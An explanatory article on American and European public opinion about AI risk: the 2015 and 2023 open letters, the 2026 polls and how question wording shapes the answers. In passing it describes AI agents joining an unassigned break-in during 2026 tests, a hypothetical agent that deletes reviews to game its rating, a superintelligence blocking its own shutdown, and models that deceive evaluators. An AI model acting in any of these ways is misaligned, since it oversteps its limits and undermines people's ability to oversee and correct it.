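# Public opinion about AI risk and the campaigns that try to change it

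## What the campaigns are about and how they began

Public opinion about AI risk is what ordinary people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Most surveys of it come from the United States. Since 2023, a growing number of organisations have tried to change it. They want to convince people that advanced AI could escape human control, and to get enough of them to press governments to slow or stop its development. Opponents also campaign, because they think these fears are exaggerated or that a slowdown would do more harm than the technology.

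### The danger in question

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers and users intend. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, gave an early public version of it, saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". This is difficult because nobody can give a machine an intention. Developers instead give it something it can count, such as a score or a number of finished tasks, and hope that pursuing a higher count will lead it to do what they intended.

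Suppose a hotel chain gives an AI agent (a system that can act on a computer as well as answer questions) the job of raising the chain's average guest rating. Better breakfasts would raise it, but deleting bad reviews would be quicker. An agent that deleted the reviews would meet its target, without any malice, and do nothing the manager wanted. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, described much the same worry in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He said that people give these systems fairly high-level goals, and that a system may reach its goal in a way nobody anticipated.

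The hotel manager can restore the reviews and switch the agent off, but the campaigns are about a superintelligent system that nobody could switch off. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every task. (In 2026, the White House has used "super intelligence" more loosely, for AI in general.) A superintelligent system with a slightly wrong goal would have the hotel agent's fault, but it could also foresee the manager's reaction and prevent it. It would have a reason to do so, because it couldn't reach its goal if it were switched off. This is why people talk about existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. When Elon Musk gave money for AI safety research in 2015, he spoke of scenarios "where recovery of human civilization does not occur", which need not mean that everybody dies.

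People dispute several steps of this argument. Selman shared the worry about unanticipated routes but doubted the rest. He told Popular Science that extra computing power does not bring an explosive rise in ability, because hard problems grow faster than the resources people put into them. He also doubted that computers would become great programmers. That doubt is weaker now that agents can break into other companies' servers, as some did in 2026, but their ability to do so doesn't show whether any system will reach superintelligence, or how fast.

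Critics often contrast existential risk with present harms, meaning harms that people already experience or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children, deepfakes (fake images or recordings of real people) and bias. Since the campaigns began, people have argued over which of the two deserves attention.

### Why agreement is not a vote

A campaign can persuade most of the public and still get none of the changes it wants, because politicians worry more about salience than about attitudes. An attitude, which pollsters find easy to ask about, is a person's favourable or unfavourable judgement of something, such as AI or a pause in its development. Salience is how important an issue is to that person compared with other issues.

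Dana, a hypothetical voter, is a nurse in Ohio. When a pollster asks whether the government should slow down the development of advanced AI, she says yes and means it. In November, one candidate for Congress wants to pause AI development and would cut her hospital's funding. The other would protect the funding and has never mentioned AI. Dana votes for the second candidate to protect the hospital. She has the attitude that the campaign for a pause wants, but the salience of AI is low for her, so she votes the same way she would have if she had never heard of a pause.

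A campaign that wants Dana's vote could connect AI to her hospital rather than try to convince her that AI matters more, which seems hopeless. Making that connection is a form of framing, which means stressing some aspects of an issue so that people judge it by those aspects. A leaflet about software that takes over nurses' paperwork, and later their shifts, may lead her to judge AI as an employee. A leaflet about extinction may lead her to see it as a threat to her children, or to dismiss the threat as far-fetched. Both leaflets could be entirely true. Her response may also depend on the messenger, the person or organization she hears from. She could react differently to the same leaflet if it came from her union than if it came from a technology billionaire.

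A movement-building organisation tries to win and organise public supporters, rather than only doing research or lobbying officials. It would ask Dana for her phone number, and ask her to come to a meeting, ring her senator and bring a colleague next time, because a few thousand people who do these things can matter more to a politician than a few million who agree with a pollster. The boundary is not sharp. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the non-profit behind two of the open letters below, describes itself as a think tank but also collects signatures from anyone willing to sign.

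### What "changing consciousness" can mean

Some people talk about changing the public's consciousness, not just its opinion about AI policy. The phrase refers to at least three different projects.

The most modest aim is to make people aware that an issue exists and that serious people worry about it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning from 2023, has this purpose. The centre, a non-profit in San Francisco, wrote that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many shared that concern. Knowledge is common when people also know that others have it. A hundred researchers may all be worried but keep quiet because they expect the others to laugh. A public list of names removes that reason for silence, even if nobody on it has learned anything new about AI.

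A more political project tries to give people a shared sense of grievance and the power to act on it. Its method is consciousness-raising, group discussion through which people come to see a private trouble as a shared and political one. Dana may think she lost her night shifts because she is slow with the new software. If she meets ten nurses who lost theirs in the same month, she has a different explanation and ten allies. Knowing about superintelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for this to happen.

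The most ambitious project is to change people's values or inner life, for example by making them less competitive, more compassionate or more attentive to what they are doing. Those who pursue it tend to think that if people's habits of mind stay as they are, society will misuse any powerful technology, whatever laws it passes.

These projects need different evidence. A survey can detect awareness. A shared grievance should show up in what people do, such as meetings, memberships, phone calls and strikes. Inner change is slow, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it across a whole public. A poll in which most people have heard of AI risk is therefore not evidence that they have organised, let alone become wiser.

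### The letters of 2015 and 2023

Early campaigns mostly aimed to raise awareness, and they involved experts more than the public. In early January 2015 FLI, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before, brought about 70 researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference on AI safety with no reporters present. An open letter followed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January and gives over 70 first signatories. The total later passed 11,000.

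The signatories wanted more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". They did not ask anyone to stop or slow down, so people who agreed on little else signed, including the founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to study the dangers of machine intelligence.

The press presented the letter differently. CNET and the BBC ran headlines about protecting humanity from machines, and Popular Science accused them of misleading their readers about a "pretty bloodless affair". Selman said the letter was meant to calm the public and raise nearer concerns. Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. FLI seems to have had mixed feelings about the attention, since *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) listed some fifteen outlets that had covered the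 letter, including the BBC and CNET, without complaint. Then Musk gave the institute $10 million for research, with his remark about civilisation not recovering, and the Popular Science writer added a note admitting that he had underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence. This is an early case of framing by someone other than the campaigner, because many readers saw the headlines but few saw the letter.

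That year's warnings about AI also drew hostility, though it was not aimed at the letter in particular. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", who had won 27 percent of a public vote among ten nominees (ITIF, 2016). Its president, Robert Atkinson, argued that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, and so erode support for research that would raise productivity and wages.

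The next letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), did ask for a halt. Dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. During the pause, work on existing systems could continue, and developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

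The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains the reasoning behind the letter, which FLI's staff wrote in consultation with the leading AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. FLI argued that the companies might themselves like a pause but that none dared to stop alone, and that a promise by all of them would remove the pressure to keep going. It suggested that the amount of computation used to train a model could serve as the measure of the model's power. FLI conceded that the new rules would take longer than six months, but hoped that the pause would build the political will for them.

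More than 1,100 people, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Kahn (2023) reported its launch in Fortune, and the total eventually passed 31,000. The letter had leaked onto social media before FLI was ready, and pranksters or people with worse motives had added the names of some who never signed.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the ethics of AI, and others objected that FLI had publicised a science-fiction future at the expense of what AI was already doing to people. A paper that Gebru co-wrote is the first item in the letter's list of supporting research. FLI replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive", and the letter does combine them, with one question each on propaganda, jobs, non-human minds that might replace us, and losing control of civilisation.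 Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* criticised this mixture because none of the questions describes a path to extinction, which leaves the reader with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it.

No laboratory paused, but six months later the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. It listed what had happened since: a stricter draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, and emergency meetings at the White House. The institute is not a neutral judge of the letter's influence. When the letter appeared, ChatGPT had been in public use for only four months, GPT-4 was brand new, and the European law was already in draft. The letter probably gave reporters and officials something to cite, but nobody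 can say how much of the rest would have happened without it.

The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach on 30 May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that made almost no demands. David Krueger, then an academic at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a letter because more people could agree to it. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre checked signatures by email or in person, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of those three executives appears among the prominent names on the pause letter. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement.

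DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out that the one-sentence statement leaves out what the dangers are, how to reduce them and who should do it. A chief executive could therefore sign it and go on training models. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, since warning that a product might end the world implies that the product is powerful. That suspicion is more plausible for the executives than for the professors of climate science and pandemics who also signed. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the writer respected some of the scientists on the list but was baffled by their fear, and wanted a conversation about realistic risks. Governments were more receptive. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking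 very carefully" at it.

The public had little part in this except as readers and, for the two letters, as additional signatories. FLI's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence gives the public a larger role. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". FLI counts 134,015 signatories.

### Late 2026

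By the autumn of 2026, people arguing about AI risk could point to real incidents. In July, about 700 AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had given them that target. OpenAI blamed misaligned behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, and Google, Meta and Anthropic have acknowledged incidents of their own. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) adds that most of these episodes happened during deliberately difficult tests, sometimes with weaker safeguards than usual. Anthropic's model, for example, mistook its real victims for part of the exercise. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) that many in his field would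 call that "sloppy", a criticism of the company's containment more than of its model's goals. Some company leaders now want to go slower. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that his company may change its pace to improve safety, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in September titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. President Donald Trump opposes a slowdown, and the Associated Press reported that in late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

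## What polls find, and how the wording changes the answer

Pollsters ran at least six national polls of Americans on AI between 13 September and 13 October 2026, while the summer's break-ins and Amodei's essay were in the news. The results varied because the pollsters offered different choices, and people picked whichever came closest to what they thought. In one poll, 73 percent of people were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while in another only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. Nearly half wanted to pause AI development in one poll, and very few wanted to stop it in another. The public is unlikely to have changed its mind from week to week.

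### Six polls in a month

Public First, a London research firm, conducted the earliest of these three polls, an online survey for the news outlet Politico. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes it. YouGov polled for CBS News, which published the results as *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Ipsos polled for Reuters, and The Straits Times ran the Reuters story as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

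Quinnipiac University, which runs its own polls, released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two foreign reports add details. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives the dates and the sample, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full answers on the pace of development. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran the fifth poll, and the AP's story about it is on the Boston 25 News site. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran the last poll, and ABC's summary appears in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

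| Poll | Dates in 2026 | US adults | Question about pace or regulation | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it for more benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development? | Mostly slow down; very few want a complete stop |
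| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing? | Good 55%, bad 13%, the rest unsure or no answer |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or go faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
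| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Not enough: two-thirds; about right 22% |

The AP-NORC and ABC polls used probability panels, for which a research company invites people chosen at random, so membership depends less on who enjoys filling in surveys. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and the company gives extra weight to answers from groups underrepresented in its sample. Volunteers for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than other people, which could matter when the subject is AI.

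The published margins of error range from 2 to 3.5 percentage points. They account for chance in who answered, but not for the wording of the questions, which can change the results by much more.

### How many people expect a catastrophe

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico as writing that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day." Respondents had chosen a point on a scale of risk, and the 63 percent combines the 17 percent who said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20 percent who saw a significant risk, and the 26 percent who saw a moderate one. A Russian report, 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, adds that 15 percent saw a very small risk and 7 percent saw none. The remaining 15 percent or so presumably didn't know.

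Politico's headline figure counted everyone who rated the risk "moderate", the most common answer, or higher. Politico could have summarized the same answers just as honestly by leaving out "moderate", which would have given 37 percent, or by including the next answer down, which would have shown that 78 percent of Americans saw some risk that AI destroys humanity.

The 37 percent is close to the 33 percent who told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of human extinction, but the questions still differ, so the two polls may not have measured the same belief. A "significant" risk need not be a "high" one. By most standards a 5 percent chance of everybody dying is significant, but few would rate it high. "Destroy humanity" could also cover a ruined civilisation with survivors, which "extinction" rules out. ABC's pollsters also put extinction in a list with more familiar troubles. 73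 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Someone who has just called hacking a high risk may choose a lower rating for something that has never happened. The polls were also almost four weeks apart and recruited people differently. Some of these differences may have cancelled out, so the agreement could be partly luck.

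Quinnipiac's 73 percent is higher because it measures concern about a possibility, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". It combines 38 percent who were very concerned with 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. People can be somewhat concerned about something they think will probably never happen, as most people with house insurance are about fire.

Fewer people agree when asked whether extinction is likely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

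The gap was even wider in 2023. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults on 14 April, about three weeks after the pause letter, and only 4 percent named AI as the most likely cause of human extinction. A month later, Ipsos asked more than 4,440 adults for Reuters whether AI threatened the future of humanity, and 61 percent agreed while 22 percent disagreed, according to i24NEWS's *Majority of Americans fear AI puts humanity’s future at risk*. The events of that month can't explain so large a difference. Rethink Priorities asked people to compare AI with other possible causes of extinction, while Ipsos asked about AI alone. Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and some people will agree with almost any statement a pollster puts to them.

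Suppose Dana, the nurse from Ohio, thinks there is a one in ten chance that AI will wipe people out. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned and tell Politico that the risk was moderate. She probably wouldn't tell ABC's pollsters that the risk was high, or tell Jain's that extinction was likely. If Rethink Priorities asked her for the most likely cause of extinction, she might say nuclear war. She would count as fearing for humanity in two of these polls but not in the other three, even though she answered all five honestly.

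The same thing could happen to an expert. The Straits Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, made news in September by putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. If his estimate is closer to 10 percent than to 50, he could truthfully call extinction in that time unlikely.

Because the answers depend on the wording, no single number gives the share of Americans who believe in the risk of human extinction from AI. Roughly a quarter to two-fifths of people give one of the stronger answers (likely, high, significant or worse, very concerned), and a clear majority accept that the danger is possible.

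Even people who give the strongest answers may not be thinking of the danger that campaigns describe. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. In the CBS News poll, most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Someone who fears a terrorist using a chatbot can be very concerned about human survival without having heard of the alignment problem. A campaign that quotes the 73 percent as support for its views about losing control of AI is counting some people who are instead afraid of humans misusing it.

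### Slow down, pause or stop

Quinnipiac's poll let people say that AI companies should slow down but not stop, and this was the most popular of its four answers. Politico's poll had no such option, so respondents had to choose between pausing and continuing or say they didn't know. According to Digi24's Romanian report on the Politico poll, *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, people who chose the pause were agreeing that AI is already good enough and that a halt would reduce the risks, while the alternative was to continue for the sake of "significant benefits". Many people who want a slowdown probably chose the pause because it was closer to their view. If everyone who would choose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll also chose "pause" in Politico's, they would account for 30 of the 48 percentage points for a pause, and the other 18 would have to come from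 people with milder views.

This also helps to explain why CBS found so few people who wanted to stop AI. CBS asked about stopping it completely, while the 30 percent in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". A pause for safety testing is much easier to support than a permanent stop.

Both sides can use the results of Quinnipiac's question. A campaigner can correctly say that 77 percent of Americans want AI companies to slow down or stop, while an opponent can correctly say that 66 percent chose something other than a stop. Both totals include the 47 percent who want a slowdown.

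Some pollsters mention a drawback of the policy, which ought to make support more meaningful. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed it. But slower development is hardly a drawback to the 77 percent who wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway. Mentioning a loss that people would care about, such as a new medical treatment arriving five years late, would be a harder test.

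The downside of slowing AI development that politicians mention most is falling behind China. Poll results appear to conflict on whether the public shares this concern. Most people in the CBS poll thought that the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of the same week, 73 percent said it was more important for the country to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported an even wider gap in a December 2025 Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

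Most likely, people want both safety and competition with China, and say so when they can give both answers. When Reuters and Fox made them choose, most chose safety. In a single Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent said it was important to compete with China, but 81 percent put safety ahead of leading in innovation, El Balad reports. The wording of these choices also favours safety. Few people will speak against developing AI "responsibly", and the question leaves out what responsible development would involve and how far ahead China might get. An equally slanted question, such as whether America should let China build superintelligence first, would presumably get a different answer.

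A question that asks people only whether something is important gives them no reason to say no. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 percent thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. These figures are more useful for comparing priorities than on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people gave the same importance to protecting workers, but only about half did so for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

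Support for regulation is broad however pollsters ask about it, so this is one of the safer findings. Two-thirds of the people in the ABC poll said that the federal government was doing too little. In a Fox News poll of registered voters in May, 40 percent said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). It is much less clear what people mean by regulation, since an independent test, a licence and a ban on superintelligence would all count.

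Comparing different pollsters' questions can suggest how the wording affected the answers, but it can't prove it, because the samples and dates differ too. A survey experiment could, because researchers randomly give people different messages or different versions of a question and compare their answers. If Politico had offered half of its sample "slow down" as a third choice, the drop in support for a pause would have shown how many people had chosen a pause only because there was no milder option.

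### What happens to people who aren't sure

In ABC's poll, 57 percent of people said AI is bad for society and 42 percent said it is good. Three weeks earlier, 39 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had called its effect on society negative and only 11 percent positive. The number of people who think well of AI can't plausibly have almost quadrupled in three weeks. Almost everyone in the ABC poll picked a side, but half the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer. Many Americans seem to have only a slight opinion of AI, which they will give if a pollster presses them.

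Questions about speed may show something similar. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent about the right pace and 2 percent too slowly, while 16 percent were not sure. AP-NORC's September figures were 64 percent too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow, which leaves almost nobody unsure.

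The share who think AI is moving too fast is practically the same in both surveys, but the shares giving other answers differ. Most of the unsure people in Pew's survey would probably have said "about right" or "too slow" if they had been made to choose. This is a guess, because seven eventful months passed between the surveys and some people may have changed their minds. If it's correct, the worried majority holds its view more firmly than the minority who are content with the pace.

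Headlines often leave out undecided respondents. In Politico's poll, 48 percent supported a pause, which is less than half of the public but about 60 percent of those who chose a side. An advocate could use either figure. The 22 percent who didn't know may matter more to a campaign than the exact size of its lead, since there are enough of them to reverse it.

### Polls that campaigners pay for

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for stricter control of AI, paid for a 2023 poll that is a useful example of how polling can go wrong. YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans, and 72 percent wanted to slow down AI development while 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The poll also found that 82 percent of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves.

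The problem with the poll is what the institute chose to ask, not the fieldwork, which a respectable company did. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes the main question as a choice between slowing down and speeding up. That contrast makes it easy to forget the people who are content with the present speed, who later polls suggest are between a fifth and a quarter of Americans. The reported result also doesn't show what people would give up for a slowdown, who they think should enforce it, or whether they would want it if China carried on.

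The Vox writer, who had published a case for slowing AI down five months earlier, called the 72 percent "whopping" and hoped it would embolden policymakers. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in his newsletter that the results seemed to show that elite and popular opinion diverge. He may have been right, but a question that doesn't mention the drawbacks of a slowdown is a weak test of that claim. AI executives who oppose a slowdown have usually thought about the competition, which someone answering a survey on her phone may not have considered.

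A sponsor can also bias a poll by asking forty fair questions and publishing only the ten results it likes. The best protection is to publish the topline results, which list the wording of each question and the percentages. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) does this for a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It reports that the sample came from web panels and that the weighting took account of whether people had passed attention checks, which catch those who click without reading. Because the poll covered likely voters rather than all adults, its figures aren't directly comparable with Pew's.

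The institute's report on public support for AI safety, AI Policy Institute (2026), also presents both sides of the debate over regulation. It first gives the opponents' argument that premature rules would forfeit the gains from AI and cede ground to China. It then gives the supporters' reply, which cites cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs, the demands of data centres, and models that deceive their evaluators and resist shutdown. That is reasonable in a report by an organisation with a view, but a pollster who read out the same passage before asking about regulation would give the supporters an advantage, because their case comes last and has the more frightening examples.

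Examples inside a question can have this effect too. In 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent said yes, 17 percent said no and 20 percent were unsure. The question gives people frightening examples before they have thought of any themselves. It is also about what could happen, and almost any powerful technology could be dangerous, so it is perhaps surprising that more than a third of people didn't say yes.

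In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had called for a pause in a letter two years earlier, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proved safe. That is about 15 points more than supported the pause in Politico's poll a year later, even though the incidents of summer 2026 had happened in between. The safety condition probably raised support, and the lack of a rival option may have too. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's respondents also supported slow, heavily regulated development. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third of them must have supported both policies, which a government could not carry out at once. Both answers seem to express a general wish for caution.

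Still, campaigners' polls are sometimes close to other pollsters'. Demand Progress also asked whether AI companies should have to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and 76 percent said yes. Quinnipiac, which is not a campaign group, found 86 percent support for independent safety standards, even after warning respondents that the standards might slow development. The AI Policy Institute's 72 percent is not far above the 63 or 64 percent who told Pew and AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. These results are probably right about the direction of public opinion, but their size is more doubtful, particularly when the policy is drastic and the question doesn't mention its drawbacks.

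Journalists can add their own claims to a poll's findings. Shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. That opposition is an attitude, but the headline said it could affect how people vote.

### Canada and Europe

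Most of what pollsters know about fear of AI comes from the United States, but Politico's survey covered 12,407 people across the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Everyone answered the same questions in the same weeks, so the countries' results can be compared more directly than the results of different American polls.

The differences between countries were small. Support for a pause was 50.8 percent in Britain, 50.2 in Canada, 48.3 in France, 47.7 in the United States and 45.1 in Germany. If each country had about 2,000 respondents, chance could explain the gap between Germany and the United States, but probably not the gap between Germany and Britain. A relatively large share of people in Spain, 39.8 percent, wanted development to continue. More than half of the people in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and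 Digi24 puts the share at almost two-thirds in France, Britain, Canada and the United States. In several countries, a majority also found it acceptable to fall behind others if that meant a safer and more responsible approach.

Translating a response scale changes it slightly, since the French or German word for "moderate" may sound stronger or weaker than the English one. Translation affects the pause question less, because "pause" means much the same thing in any language.

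Coverage of the survey also shows how quickly a result can be attached to the wrong question. 72news.ru, using figures from the news agency TASS, reported that 50.8 percent of Britons see risks of this kind from AI, but that was the share who wanted a pause. A higher share saw at least a moderate risk, so the mistake made Europeans seem less worried than they were.

All six countries are rich Western democracies where people had probably read much the same warnings from the same companies. Their agreement suggests that the American figures are not unique to American politics. We can infer very little from it about India, Nigeria or China, where people may expect different things from AI and have different reasons to trust or distrust those who control it.

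### Whether opinion has moved

Differences between polls from different years don't establish a trend if the questions changed. In 2023, 61 percent of Americans agreed that AI threatened the future of humanity, and in 2026, 73 percent were concerned about human survival, but this doesn't show that fear rose. Similarly, 72 percent wanted to slow AI down in 2023 and 55 percent said in 2026 that a slowdown would be a good thing, which doesn't show that the desire for caution fell. In 2023, 48 percent told Rethink Priorities that they expected AI to do more good than harm, while in 2026, 34 percent told Quinnipiac that it would do so in their day-to-day lives. Some of that apparent decline in optimism may be real, but we can't tell how much from these two polls.

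To measure a trend in opinion, pollsters have to ask the same question of the same kind of sample each time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how to report one. The centre asked 1,330 adults its core questions about AI in February and March and asked 1,320 in June and July, and it prints both sets of answers under each question.

Answers to repeated questions mostly suggest that Americans are slowly becoming more negative about AI. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share who thought businesses were not transparent enough about their use of AI rose from 73 to 76 percent. Changes of this size could be partly due to chance. The larger rise in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good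 in education, from 54 to 64 percent, is harder to attribute to chance.

Gallup (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. That is down slightly from 31 percent in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024, so whether trust has risen or fallen depends on the starting year.

Views of AI's effects changed little over the summer of 2026, even though AI agents had broken into a real company and 69 percent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. The share who called AI's effect on society negative rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. That was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March, but if the August sample was about as large as September's, a difference of up to 4 points could be chance. Answers to Quinnipiac's question about day-to-day life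 also barely changed between March and September. The clearest change between the two Quinnipiac polls was in opposition to a new data centre in people's own area, which 최 reports rose from 65 to 72 percent.

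## Where people's views of AI come from

Surveys can show who fears AI and who likes it, but rarely why. Most researchers ask people about their background, habits and opinions in the same interview, so they learn which answers go together but not which came first. An experiment has tested the effect of expected job losses, but for most other influences researchers have only a correlation and a plausible explanation.

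### Use, work and money

*Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) reports that the best predictor of what people in Britain think of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is how much they use them. Use could improve someone's opinion. For example, a person who gets a chatbot's help with a difficult letter to their landlord has a good experience to weigh against the warnings they have read. But people who already like AI are also more likely to try it, and the correlation alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

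A hospital that required every nurse on one ward to use a chatbot could provide better evidence of whether using AI makes people fonder of it, because enthusiasm for AI would no longer determine who used it. Even if it does, it may not change what they think about superintelligence. Someone can be grateful for a chatbot's help and still suspect that a much more capable system would be dangerous.

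The evidence about jobs is better. Northeastern University (2026) describes a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada by Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues. In one part, they varied the chance that AI would bring a net gain in jobs. As the odds worsened, support for companies that adopted AI fell, more sharply among women than men. Because the researchers set the odds, the respondents' earlier opinions of AI can't explain the drop. But the question was about employment in general. People who think their own jobs are at risk may react more strongly, or may persuade themselves that they won't lose them.

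The same study helps to explain why women tend to be warier of AI than men. NDTV reports that in November 2023 the researchers asked people to rate, on a scale from one to ten, whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38. Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so the typical woman in the study was hardly opposed to AI. Magistro and her colleagues attribute the gap partly to women being less willing to take risks of any kind, which the researchers measured with questions about lotteries, and partly to women's work being more exposed to disruption by AI. Women were more sceptical than men only when the economic outcome was uncertain, which suggests that the gap has more to do with attitudes to risk than with technology.

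In *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, women reported more anxiety about AI than men did, and less use and knowledge of it. Their lower use may be a cause of their anxiety or a result of it.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that the Seismic Foundation ran in June 2025 of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31 percent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Optimism was concentrated among men and the better-off, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about harm. Someone with savings has less to fear from losing her job to AI. But she probably also has a different kind of job and is more likely to trust existing institutions, so we can't tell how much of her optimism comes from the money.

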